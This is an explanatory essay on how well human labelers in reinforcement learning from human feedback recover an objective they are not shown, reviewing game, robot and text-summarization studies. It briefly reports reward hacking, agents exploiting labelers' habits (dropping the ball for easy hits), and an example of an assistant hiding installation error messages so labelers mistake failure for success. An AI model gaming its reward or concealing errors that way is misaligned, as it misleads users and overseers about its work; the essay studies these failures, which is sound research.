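# How well human labelers recover an objective they are not shown

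## What does it mean to judge behavior for an objective one cannot see?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. Developers use it when they can recognize good behavior but cannot write a formula for it, as with a helpful answer or a backflip by a simulated robot. The people who judge, called labelers, are often paid contractors. They read a short task description, look at two samples of behavior and pick the better one. The description is based on an objective held by the designers, who build the system and know (or think they know) what they want from it. That objective would rank all possible behaviors, and this ranking is the intended ordering. The labelers see only the description and the behavior, so the question is how much of the intended ordering their choices reproduce.

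*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda, bases the method on the intuition that for many tasks a user can evaluate an outcome more easily than teach the behavior that leads to it. For example, a diner can judge a dish they could not cook. But the agenda deals with one agent and one user, who judges on their own behalf. A contractor who judges for somebody else can find a choice easy and still rank the outcomes differently than that person would.

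### From objective to policy

An objective reaches the finished system in four steps. Designers write a task description, and labelers use it to judge samples of behavior. A neural network called the reward model then learns to predict the labelers' choices. Finally, a training algorithm adjusts the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions or words, until the reward model gives its outputs high scores. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe all four steps for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, wrote instructions for them, answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt.

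The objective can get lost at any of these handovers, even before a labeler starts work. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training data. For the final evaluations they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the team really cared about. A labeler who followed the training instructions perfectly would have produced data that reflected priorities the designers did not quite hold. Labelers then fill in whatever the description leaves open. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published practice, reports that they keep substantial discretion even after training and screening. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward model can learn the wrong objective even from correct labels, since many reward functions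 fit the same data. A policy under strong optimization also tends to find behavior that scores well but is bad, which researchers call reward hacking.

Developers can find a reward model's errors by comparing its predictions with fresh labels, but they have no such check on the labelers' errors when labels are the only standard. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose labels trained it. A good result shows that the model fits those people's judgments, but not whether the judgments capture what the designers care about.

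### Comparing pairs

Most RLHF data consist of comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularized the method with experiments on Atari games and simulated robots. The researchers showed labelers two clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked in which one "better things happen". Labelers could also declare a tie or say they could not tell. The researchers preferred comparisons to scores because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them.

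To get from choices to rewards, researchers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp(R_A)}{\exp(R_A) + \exp(R_B)}$$

Here $R_A$ is the partial return of clip A, the sum of the rewards within it, and $R_B$ is the same for clip B. Only the difference between the two returns affects the probability, since dividing the numerator and denominator by $\exp(R_A)$ leaves $1/(1 + \exp(R_B - R_A))$. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who wins. For clips worth 2 and 1, the labeler picks the better one 73 percent of the time. For clips worth 10 and 4, the figure is 99.8 percent. So a labeler who behaves as the formula describes errs most often when the returns are close and the worse clip is only slightly worse.

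Training then looks for the rewards that make the labelers' actual choices least surprising. It does so by minimizing a loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$$

If the reward model gives a 73 percent chance that the labeler will choose A over B, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss when the labeler chooses A and 1.31 when the labeler chooses B. A choice to which the model gave a 0.2 percent chance adds about 6, so a handful of such labels will change the rewards a lot. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and the resulting reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measuring device.

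In ideal conditions, the procedure can recover everything needed to identify the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem of Joar Skalse and colleagues: if labelers observe everything that happens and choose with the probabilities in the formula, then those probabilities, taken over all pairs, determine the total reward of every possible course of events up to one added constant. This follows because each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in reward, and the differences determine the whole scale except its zero point, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

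All the information about the size of a difference comes from labelers' inconsistency. Someone who never errs gives the same answers whether four clips are worth 10, 4, 2 and 1 or 4, 3, 2 and 1. Designers usually can't observe this inconsistency directly. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money. Real mistakes also don't follow the formula very closely. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that a labeler answers at random, reasoning that people slip at some constant rate no matter how obvious the answer is. With that correction, a clip worth 10 still loses to a clip worth 4 about one time in twenty.

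### What counts as the right answer

To call a label wrong, one must first settle whose ordering the labeler was supposed to reproduce. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles. Labelers may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may supply evidence about some fact, such as whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive. Or they may have their own authority as representatives of the public, in which case there is no outside ordering to reproduce. The problem of recovering a hidden objective arises in the first two roles, which can merge because designers may want whatever is in fact true or harmless.

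An experiment also needs a ground truth, a measure of the intended ordering. The cleanest is a programmed reward, such as a game score or a formula over a robot's position and speed. Researchers can then build a scripted labeler that always prefers the clip with the higher reward, and compare people with it. But tasks with a programmed reward don't need human labelers in the first place. The reward may also depend on things no labeler could know. The standard versions of Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks penalize large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, but the team removed the penalty because torques are invisible in a video. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed from the ground truth the sort of thing labelers would have missed, so their results cannot show how much such omissions affect performance.

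For text, researchers often fall back on the designers' own judgments as the standard. This is natural when labelers are there to extend those judgments, but designers disagree with each other. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that its researchers picked the same best text out of four only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. A labeler who disagrees with one designer may therefore agree with another. Designers can also all be wrong about a matter of fact.

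Verified answers, such as an exam answer key, a checked mathematical solution, or tests that a program must pass, avoid that problem, but they cover less than they seem to. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) note in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that automatic checks in mathematics usually skip the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that software tests are always incomplete. An answer key also covers only correctness, so it can't show whether a reader could follow the explanation.

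Ouyang and colleagues concede that their labelers were not the users who wrote the prompts, so a labeler's reading of a prompt could differ from what the user meant. The labelers also could not see where an answer would end up. Asking the user would settle what was meant but not always what was good, because a person who asks a question seldom knows the answer, and because more than one person's needs may be involved. Ouyang and colleagues give the case of a business customer who wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which those people may not want.

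### Measuring how close a labeler comes

The simplest measure is label match, the share of pairs on which the labeler and the ground truth prefer the same item. Random guessing would score 50 percent on average. For reward models, researchers call this measure accuracy. It depends on which pairs one tests and can be misleading when they are unlike those that come up in training, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). The same caution applies to human labelers. Rank correlation measures the same agreement for a whole ranking. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of all pairs. It runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one and, without ties, equals twice the label match minus one.

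Neither measure reflects which pairs a labeler got wrong. For example, two labelers might each make one mistake when comparing four clips with true rewards of 10, 4, 2 and 1.

| | Ranking, best first (true rewards) | Pairs matched | Kendall's tau | True reward of favorite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 10, 4, 2, 1 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Labeler who swaps the top two | 4, 10, 2, 1 | 5 of 6 | 0.67 | 4 |
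| Labeler who swaps the bottom two | 10, 4, 1, 2 | 5 of 6 | 0.67 | 10 |

Both labelers match five of the six pairs, but an agent that learns to produce its labeler's favorite clip earns 4 with the labeler who swaps the top two and 10 with the other. This gap can be made arbitrarily large, because if the best clip were worth 1,000, the labeler who swaps the top two would still match five of the six pairs and would still favor a clip worth 4. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves the general point that the rate of pairwise errors across all problems does not bound the reward lost.

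Experiments with reward models bear this out. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and compared accuracy with the gain in true reward; the correlation stayed below 0.4 and in some settings was negative. (Their "true" reward came from yet another reward model, so this is evidence about the measure and not about people.)

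Shang and colleagues also show that some errors help. In one simulation, the best output had a reward of 1, a mediocre but more likely one had 0.8, and all others had −1. When they trained on the true rewards, the policy concentrated on the mediocre output and stayed there for a long time. When they wrongly scored the mediocre output at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

When researchers have no ground truth they often report inter-labeler agreement. The raw rate flatters, because two people who flip coins agree half the time, so statisticians correct it with a family of measures called kappa:

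$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Ouyang and colleagues' training labelers agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons, which is a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement was one half. Labelers can agree closely and still all be wrong. For example, two labelers who make the same mistake of swapping the top two clips, and otherwise agree, have a kappa of 1.

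Something similar happened in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024), where 50 people judged each pair of clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round of labeling to 0.45 in the last. After that last round, the agents trained on the human labels fell behind those trained on scripted ones.

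Normalized return measures how well an agent trained on the labels performs. It is that agent's true reward divided by the true reward of an agent trained on the true reward itself, so 1 means that nothing was lost. In the first round of Metcalf and colleagues' experiment, the majority vote matched the scripted labeler on 71 percent of pairs for standing, 75 percent for walking and 58 percent for running. After a short period of training on those human labels, the normalized returns were 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01. Running had the lowest agreement but the highest normalized return. I would not take the 1.01 as evidence of much skill, since running is the hardest of the three tasks and an agent trained on the true reward had probably not made much progress by then either.

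### Three gaps between objective and label

A low label match does not show why the labels were wrong. Three causes are easy to confuse, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

Labelers may misread the objective, applying the wrong standard even when they can see everything they need to judge the behavior. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT, whose instructions told labelers to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A labeler cannot tell from this whether to apply company policy, a personal sense of those words or the standards of some community. Coyne expects such instructions to yield a mixture of all of these, and suggests that this may partly explain why labelers so often disagree. No experiment supports this suggestion, but it is plausible. Christiano and colleagues wrote detailed instructions to prevent misreading. They specified which joint counts as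 the center of a robot, and told labelers that an arm near its target for half the clip and far away for the rest does worse than one at a moderate distance throughout.

No wording of the instructions helps labelers who understand the objective but cannot see what it depends on. Lang and colleagues give the example of a software assistant that hides the error messages from a failed installation. A labeler who wants working software and takes silence for success will prefer this assistant to one that shows the errors. In their model, the labeler still follows the Bradley-Terry formula, but uses the reward they expect given their beliefs about what happened instead of the actual reward.

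Comparisons can make such blindness worse because they don't record how much better one item was. Casper and colleagues imagine labelers who always see action A as worth 1, but who recognize action B's value of 10 in only 40 percent of cases and take it to be worth 0 in the rest. A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry fit puts A about 0.4 above B. Yet B is worth at least 4 on average, even if the overlooked cases really were worthless.

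Labelers who misunderstand the objective can give the same labels as labelers who understand it but can't tell whether an answer meets it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions labelers who reward a confident answer that is wrong. Some of them may think the designers want confidence, and a better description of the objective would correct them. Others want the truth but can't check it.

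The remaining gap arises when labelers know the objective and see everything, but rank behavior by a different rule from the one built into the learning algorithm. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the choices in it fall short of the best available, while nearly all algorithms assume people add up its rewards. If so, the error comes from how the algorithm converts the labelers' answers into rewards, and fixing it requires changing that formula rather than the labelers' instructions or who is hired.

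The formula can also fail to fit in other ways. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists preferences that run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, as happens when a different quality decides each comparison. Giving A, B and C one score each cannot reproduce that pattern. The same work cites a proof that labelers' different tastes cannot be recovered from their pooled pairwise choices. Recovering them requires rankings of three or more items.

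How much a wrong formula matters depends on the formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a theoretical comparison in which the assumption that people act optimally was not robust to any error in describing their behavior, while the Boltzmann assumption, of which Bradley-Terry is the version for pairs, was robust to quite a range of specific errors. The comparison concerned learning from people's actions, but the survey draws similar implications for learning from their judgments.

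## How well do people recover a hidden reward in games and simulated robots?

Games and simulated robots come with a programmed reward, so researchers can hide it from labelers, train an agent on the labelers' choices and measure how much of the reward the agent earns. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Their contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and compared pairs of clips, averaging three to five seconds per pair. They made 700 comparisons per robot task and 5,500 per game, which took between half an hour and five hours. As controls, the team trained some agents on a scripted labeler's choices and others on the reward itself.

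On the robot tasks, 700 human labels were enough to bring agents close to the level of those trained on the reward. The team also tried 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted labels, and by that comparison people ranged from roughly half as efficient as the scripted labeler to equally efficient, depending on the task. At the low end, 700 human labels did about as well as 350 scripted ones. On most Atari games, people did as well as the scripted labeler or slightly worse, and often about as well as it did when it gave 40 percent fewer labels. The team suspected that the shortfall came from mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same game, and irregular working hours, which bunched the labels in a few stages of training.

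These figures are less precise than they look, because each human result comes from a single training run, while the scripted results are averages of five runs on the robots and three on the games. Training runs vary a good deal, so one run can't reliably distinguish "equally efficient" from "somewhat less efficient". On Hopper, a one-legged robot, one contractor's odd schedule made progress visibly irregular. For lack of time, two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, were labeled by one of the authors, who knew the reward. The authors also labeled the behaviors that had no programmed reward, such as the backflip. Those demonstrations show that designers can teach an agent what they themselves want, but not whether other people can recover that goal.

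The team also compared the trained agents rather than the labels. An agent's score depends on the reward model and the training algorithm as well as the labeler, which matters for several later results.

### What the contractors knew

The instructions left the contractors little to guess. For Swimmer, the instruction was that the center of the robot "should move to the right as fast as possible". The programmed rewards were simple functions of distances, positions and velocities, so the wording nearly restated them, and everything the instructions mentioned was visible on screen. The robot experiments therefore test whether people can apply a stated rule to a short video, and are much weaker evidence of whether people can work out an objective from a vague description.

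Human labels clearly beat scripted ones on only one robot task, the four-legged Ant, and the wording of the instructions may be why. Contractors were told to prefer an upright robot to a fallen one, and to compare speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but added it to the other terms, so enough speed could make up for a fall. A contractor who followed the instructions perfectly would therefore sometimes have contradicted the scripted labeler. The researchers credit the gain to the upright rule. If they are right, the agent earned more of the true reward because the task description passed on the designers' knowledge of how to teach a robot to walk.

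Some choices in the set-up made the contractors' job easier. The comparison left out the torque penalty, so it covers only objectives that labelers can observe. This probably makes labelers look better than they would on tasks where something important is hidden. Atari contractors also had to play each game for five minutes before labeling, which gave them a sense of the game that a written description alone would not. The instructions also supplied rough weights. In the space shooter BeamRider, for example, hitting an enemy ship was "good" and being hit was "very bad".

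Another instruction brought people's judgments closer to what the algorithm assumed. Contractors were told to consider only what they saw in the clip and ignore how the agent had got there, so they were not to give an agent credit for having more lives left or being on a later level. This is close to asking for the partial return. It makes the labels easier to learn from, but it also prevents the experiment from showing how people rank clips without being told what to ignore.

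Other precautions made the test stricter. The team blacked out the on-screen Atari score, which would have revealed the reward. They also stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over or a player died, because an agent can learn from early endings that falling is bad, even without labels. These changes left the labels as the agents' only guidance about the task, so the agents' success is good evidence that the contractors' choices carried information about the reward.

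### Paying for progress

Enduro is a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking other cars. An agent that steers at random almost never overtakes a car, so the game's reward gives it nothing to learn from. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent got closer to passing a car, and the reward model learned to reward that progress. This is an example of reward shaping, which means rewarding steps toward a goal to help the agent reach it. The agent trained on the contractors' labels beat the one trained on the actual reward.

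How much human labels help depends on the learning algorithm. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, repeated the experiment with a different algorithm. On Enduro, they list a score of 0 for the 2017 agents trained on scripted labels and about 1,600 for their own agents, without any human help. In 2017, human labels had made up for the algorithm's poor exploration. The new algorithm explored better, so human labels no longer gave an advantage on the game.

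Ibarz and colleagues tested nine games and gave their agents recordings of an expert player to start from. They collected up to 6,800 labels per game from contractors with no experience in reinforcement learning. As in 2017, they told the contractors to judge only what the clip showed. Each setting again had only one run with human labels, compared with three with the scripted labeler. Human labels did better than scripted ones only in BeamRider. In most games the two were similar, and in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge the human labels were clearly worse.

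A bad result with human labels can have four causes. The reward model may fail to fit the labels, the agent may fail to maximize the learned reward, the labelers may make mistakes, or they may be applying a different standard from the game's. The team found that reward models fitted to scripted labels mostly tracked the game score well, which is evidence against the first cause. To measure the effect of mistakes, they had the scripted labeler give wrong answers at various rates. They estimated the contractors' mistake rate at 5 to 10 percent, and errors at that rate did little harm in most games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that few comparisons give the agent any useful information.

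The most likely remaining explanation in Pong and Breakout is that the labelers judged play by a different standard from the game's score. They cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. The 2017 instructions for Breakout list hitting the ball first, ahead of breaking the blocks that earn points. If the 2018 contractors received the same instructions, they may have been following them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labelers marked down clips in which the player died, although the game's score doesn't penalize death, and the agent became passive.

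The habit that helped in Enduro did harm elsewhere. The difference seems to be whether an agent can keep collecting the intermediate reward without reaching the goal. A car that keeps gaining on the one in front will eventually pass it, but a Breakout player can hit the ball, drop it and hit it again, and an explorer can avoid dying by never moving. The researchers also noticed that labelers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They describe the result as "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive behavior. The clips lasted only 1.7 seconds, so labelers could not foresee these loops.

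Results on Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid changing the color of its tiles, suggest that labelers can miss details and still convey the objective. In 2017 the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of the game might be confusing. The clips were just as short in 2018, and the reward model trained on human labels did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two. But its total reward over stretches of 1,000 steps followed the game's score well, and the agent did about as well with human labels as with scripted ones. The expert recordings probably helped, since they also made scripted labels work much better on this game.

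Even with error-free scripted labels and expert recordings, the 2018 agents scored far below an agent that had the same recordings and full access to the reward: 85 against 310 in Breakout, 35,000 against 106,000 in Hero, and 500 against 12,400 in Seaquest. The comparison is uneven because the labels covered less than 1 percent of what the agents did. But part of the gap arises because a comparison records which clip is better and not by how much. A clip worth 10 gets the same label against one worth 11 as against one worth 100. In Seaquest, the labels failed to convey how much more a completed rescue was worth than a shot fish. Matching the scripted labeler is therefore easier than recovering the reward.

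### Fifty people on every pair

Unlike the experiments above, a study by Metcalf and colleagues directly measured how often people chose the clip with the higher reward. Its 2,033 participants, from 46 countries, compared clips of a simulated two-legged walker that had to stand, walk or run. They labeled clips in ten rounds, one every 20,000 training steps. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs per task, and the majority vote became the label. Before the first round, the walker's movements were not yet aimed at any task, so the team could use the same clips for all three tasks and ask which was the better example of standing, of walking and of running.

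The first-round match rates of 58 to 75 percent probably understate how often people recognized the better clip. The crowd sometimes declared a tie, but the scripted labeler never did, because two clips almost never have exactly the same return. Each tie therefore counts as a mismatch. If the crowd had declared ties on a fifth of the running pairs, an overall match rate of 58 percent would mean a rate of 72.5 percent on the pairs where it chose a clip.

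The agents' normalized returns changed over the course of training:

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round only | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Full training, up to the last round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Full training, after the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
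| | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Labels that matched on only 58 percent of running pairs could still give a normalized return of 1.01 because the team compared agents at the same point in training, after only 20,000 steps. For example, a good runner might eventually earn 600 per episode, while after 20,000 steps even the agent trained on the true reward might earn just 30. An agent trained on poor labels that also earns 30 would then have a normalized return of 1, though neither can run. Almost any labels would have scored near 1 at that stage. The other results for running fit this explanation. Scripted labels reached 0.96, and even the 100 pairs on which people agreed least gave 0.87.

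The early human lead on standing and walking is harder to dismiss, since the clips were identical and only the labels differed. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the lead to how ties are handled. When two clips both show a figure flailing on the ground, people call it a tie, but the scripted labeler still picks a winner based on a tiny difference in reward, and the reward model is then trained to fit that choice. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by letting the scripted labeler call close pairs ties.

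Late in training the scripted labeler pulled ahead, by 0.96 to 0.61 on standing. The comparison is less clean by then, because each agent was producing its own clips and the two labelers were no longer judging the same ones. The researchers conclude that people struggle to guide an agent whose behavior is already close to the target. Their agreement figures don't fit easily with this. Kappa rose over the ten rounds, which they read as a sign that the comparisons were getting easier. On standing, label match also rose slightly toward the end, while the crowd-trained agent stayed far behind. This could be explained if the crowd got most pairs right but shared a few errors about the best clips, like the labeler in the previous section who swaps the top two, but the published figures don't show whether that happened.

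The team also tested whether agreement could identify the good labels. They trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, on 100 random pairs, and on the 100 with the least agreement. In that order, the normalized returns were 0.55, 0.66 and 0.44 for standing, and 0.56, 0.87 and 0.49 for walking. Random pairs gave the best returns in both tasks, and the most disputed pairs gave the worst. Perhaps people agree most on pairs that are so obvious that the reward model learns little from them.

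Finally, the agent that people had taught to "walk" was running, with both feet off the ground at once. The instructions largely explain this. The team reused the 2017 text for walking, in which the first criterion is that the robot's center moves to the right and the tiebreaker is that it is high up. The text doesn't mention feet, so a labeler who followed it had no reason to mark down a run. The programmed reward didn't penalize running much either, since the agent's normalized return in this period was 0.80. The labels and the reward agreed fairly well, but neither captured what "walk" means.

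### When the programmed reward is the worse guide

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preference Transformer* that the reward used to judge people's choices is sometimes itself at fault. They labeled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset themselves, for a four-legged robot in a maze, walking and hopping robots, and a robot arm. They compared their choices with those of a scripted labeler and found "quite high" disagreement on all tasks.

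In one pair of clips from the maze, the scripted labeler preferred the robot closer to the goal even though it had flipped over, and the human labeler chose the other one. In a second pair, the scripted labeler ignored which way the robot was heading. In a third, it preferred a two-legged walker that was falling down. A three-second clip can end before the fall lowers the walker's reward. Over a whole episode, the same reward would probably have ranked the two walkers as the human did, so this disagreement comes more from adding up reward over a short clip than from the reward itself. The human labelers were looking at what would happen next, which resembles the idea that people judge clips by regret.

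This is strong evidence about scripted labelers but weak evidence about hidden objectives, because the labelers were the designers and had written down their own criteria beforehand. The maze instructions were to rank a fallen robot lower even if it is closer to the goal, and the walker instructions were to do the same for a robot that is about to fall. When the labelers disagreed with the reward, they were following their own rule, which they then judged to be right. Few people would object to that judgment for a falling walker. The maze examples deserve more caution, because *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) leaves the maze out of its experiments over what it calls a crucial bug in the maze's software.

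In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a paper on robot learning, the labelers were five volunteers rather than the designers. After reading a task description and doing a short practice round, they compared clips with each clip's total reward shown above it to help with close calls. In the kind of pair the paper illustrates, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower reward. A movement that scores well can look clumsy or roundabout to a person watching it. The paper doesn't give a rate over all pairs, so this may be uncommon. But where it happened, the volunteers could see which clip scored higher, so their disagreement with the reward didn't come from a lack of that information.

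One might expect labels that contradict the reward to produce agents that earn less of it. Whether they did depended on the reward model. The standard kind scores each moment of a clip by itself and adds the scores with equal weight. The model that Kim and colleagues propose takes into account what happened earlier in the clip and learns how much each moment matters:

$$R_A = \sum_t w_t \, r_t$$

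Here $r_t$ is the reward the model assigns at moment $t$, given everything up to then, and $w_t$ is the weight of that moment. The sum replaces the partial return in the Bradley-Terry formula. After training, the weights peaked at events such as a decisive turn or a flip. The table gives average scores under the programmed reward. A score of 100 means expert performance in the maze and on the walking and hopping tasks, and a perfect success rate with the arm.

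| Tasks | Standard model, scripted labels | Standard model, human labels | Weighted model, scripted labels | Weighted model, human labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 26.3 | 20.2 | 50.0 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping | 79.6 | 62.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 77.3 | 72.8 | 77.6 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

With the standard model, human labels lowered scores by 17 points on the walking and hopping tasks. With the weighted model, the same labels raised them by almost 4 points. The scores are noisy, with a standard deviation above 30 on one of the hopping datasets, so the small gain means little, but the disappearance of the large deficit is more significant. The human labels contained enough information about the reward to train a good agent, and the standard model had failed to extract it.

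Changing the training algorithm can also reverse the comparison. An and colleagues combined the weighted reward model with two algorithms. Scripted and human labels gave similar results with one algorithm, but agents trained with the other did much worse on scripted labels. They conclude that researchers shouldn't treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable. A gap between two agents' final scores therefore can't by itself show which labeler understood the objective better.

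### Newer comparisons

In the most recent comparison, agents trained from human labels scored nearly as well as agents trained from scripted ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from only ten labeled pairs. A network trained on videos of everyday human activities measures how similar other clips are to the labeled ones. The method then uses optimal transport, which matches labeled and unlabeled clips so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, to extend the labels to thousands of further pairs. Averaged over seven datasets, agents scored 78.6 when the original labels were scripted and 75.5 when they came from people.

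The paper also includes the score of an agent trained with every reward set to zero, a useful control that most earlier studies lack. Such an agent roughly imitates the recorded behavior it learns from, which can already be good.

| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels | All rewards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly expert recordings | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walker, recordings from training | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
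| Walker, partly expert recordings | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

An agent given no information about the objective averages 54.2. Scripted labels raise that by 24.4 points and human labels by 21.3, so human labels provided about 87 percent of the improvement that scripted labels did. On the walker dataset with expert recordings, agents trained with human labels apparently did worse than agents trained with none, scoring 90.8 against 100.7, although the spread between runs is 7 or 8 points in both cases. Half of those recordings show an expert, so an agent does well by copying them, and a flawed reward can only make it do worse.

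Four people with no robotics background labeled the door, drawer, plate and puck tasks and did nearly as well as the scripted labeler, averaging 67.2 against its 67.6. This is encouraging, but each task had only ten pairs, which left few chances to disagree, and anyone can recognize the goal of opening a door. For the walker and the hopper, Luu and colleagues reused expert labels that the *Preference Transformer* team made in 2023, and all of the loss on the walker comes from these labels. Since the tasks differ, this doesn't show that novices label better than experts.

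They also left one hopping dataset out of the comparison. They used only human labels for it, because scripted labels were ineffective with every method they tried, even in large quantities. Including it would presumably have favored the human labels. Three years earlier, Kim and colleagues had found the opposite on the same dataset. With their standard reward model, scripted labels gave a score of 62.8 and human labels 11.6. Both teams used the same human labels and a training algorithm called implicit Q-learning. Since the ranking can reverse under such similar conditions, a three-point difference in the average is weak evidence that one kind of label is better.

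Papers often reuse the 2023 labels. An and colleagues trained on them, and *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) took its labels for the walking robots and a robot hand from the same collection. These datasets hold 100 or 500 pairs each, labeled by experts who worked from specific criteria and weren't guessing at somebody else's objective. Several papers that report success with "human preferences" therefore rely on the judgments of the same few people, so they are separate tests of the algorithms but not of human labelers.

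Many other researchers use scripted labels instead of human ones at this stage. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), for example, evaluates its method for training drones with labels computed from a handcrafted reward. Some researchers add errors to make the scripted labels more like human ones. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) alters 16 or 28 percent of the labels. That range is reasonable as an overall error rate, because it is above the 5 to 10 percent of slips in the Atari experiments and includes the 25 percent mismatch that Metcalf and colleagues found for walking. But random errors largely cancel out as the number of labels grows. The contractors who preferred hitting the ball to scoring points all erred in the same direction, so more labels from them would have trained the agent more strongly toward the wrong objective.

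## Do labelers of text judge what the developers had in mind?

Text tasks usually have no programmed reward to check labelers against, so researchers label some of the same items themselves and count how often the labelers make the same choice.

### A model that learned to copy

The best-documented mismatch arose at OpenAI in 2019, when Daniel Ziegler and seven colleagues trained GPT-2 on labelers' choices. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one happily and the other with vivid description. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labelers hired through Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. They had a short list of criteria and about 100 example comparisons made by the researchers. For Reddit posts, the criteria were that a summary should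 be useful, give the important points accurately, and make sense on its own. The only fault listed was including information that the post didn't contain.

Two researchers checked the labels on two of the tasks by answering a sample of 100 questions that five labelers had already answered. The table shows how often two people picked the same text out of four.

| | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
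|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% |

(The paper's main text gives 38 and 46 percent for researchers and labelers, but its detailed breakdown assigns those figures to pairs of labelers.)

Labelers seem to have diverged from the researchers for different reasons on the two tasks. If labelers aim at the same ordering as the researchers but slip more often, researchers should agree most with each other and less with labelers, and labelers should agree least among themselves, because both labelers in a pair slip. The happy continuations fit this pattern. On Reddit summaries, however, labelers agreed with one another more than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a standard of their own. The 38 percent has a margin of error of five points, so this is only weak evidence.

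The summaries show what that standard may have been. After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences from the original 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news. It copied selectively, almost always skipping an opening "hi" or "hello". Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written reference summaries for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the original to the model's summary for 55 percent of posts and 60 percent of articles.

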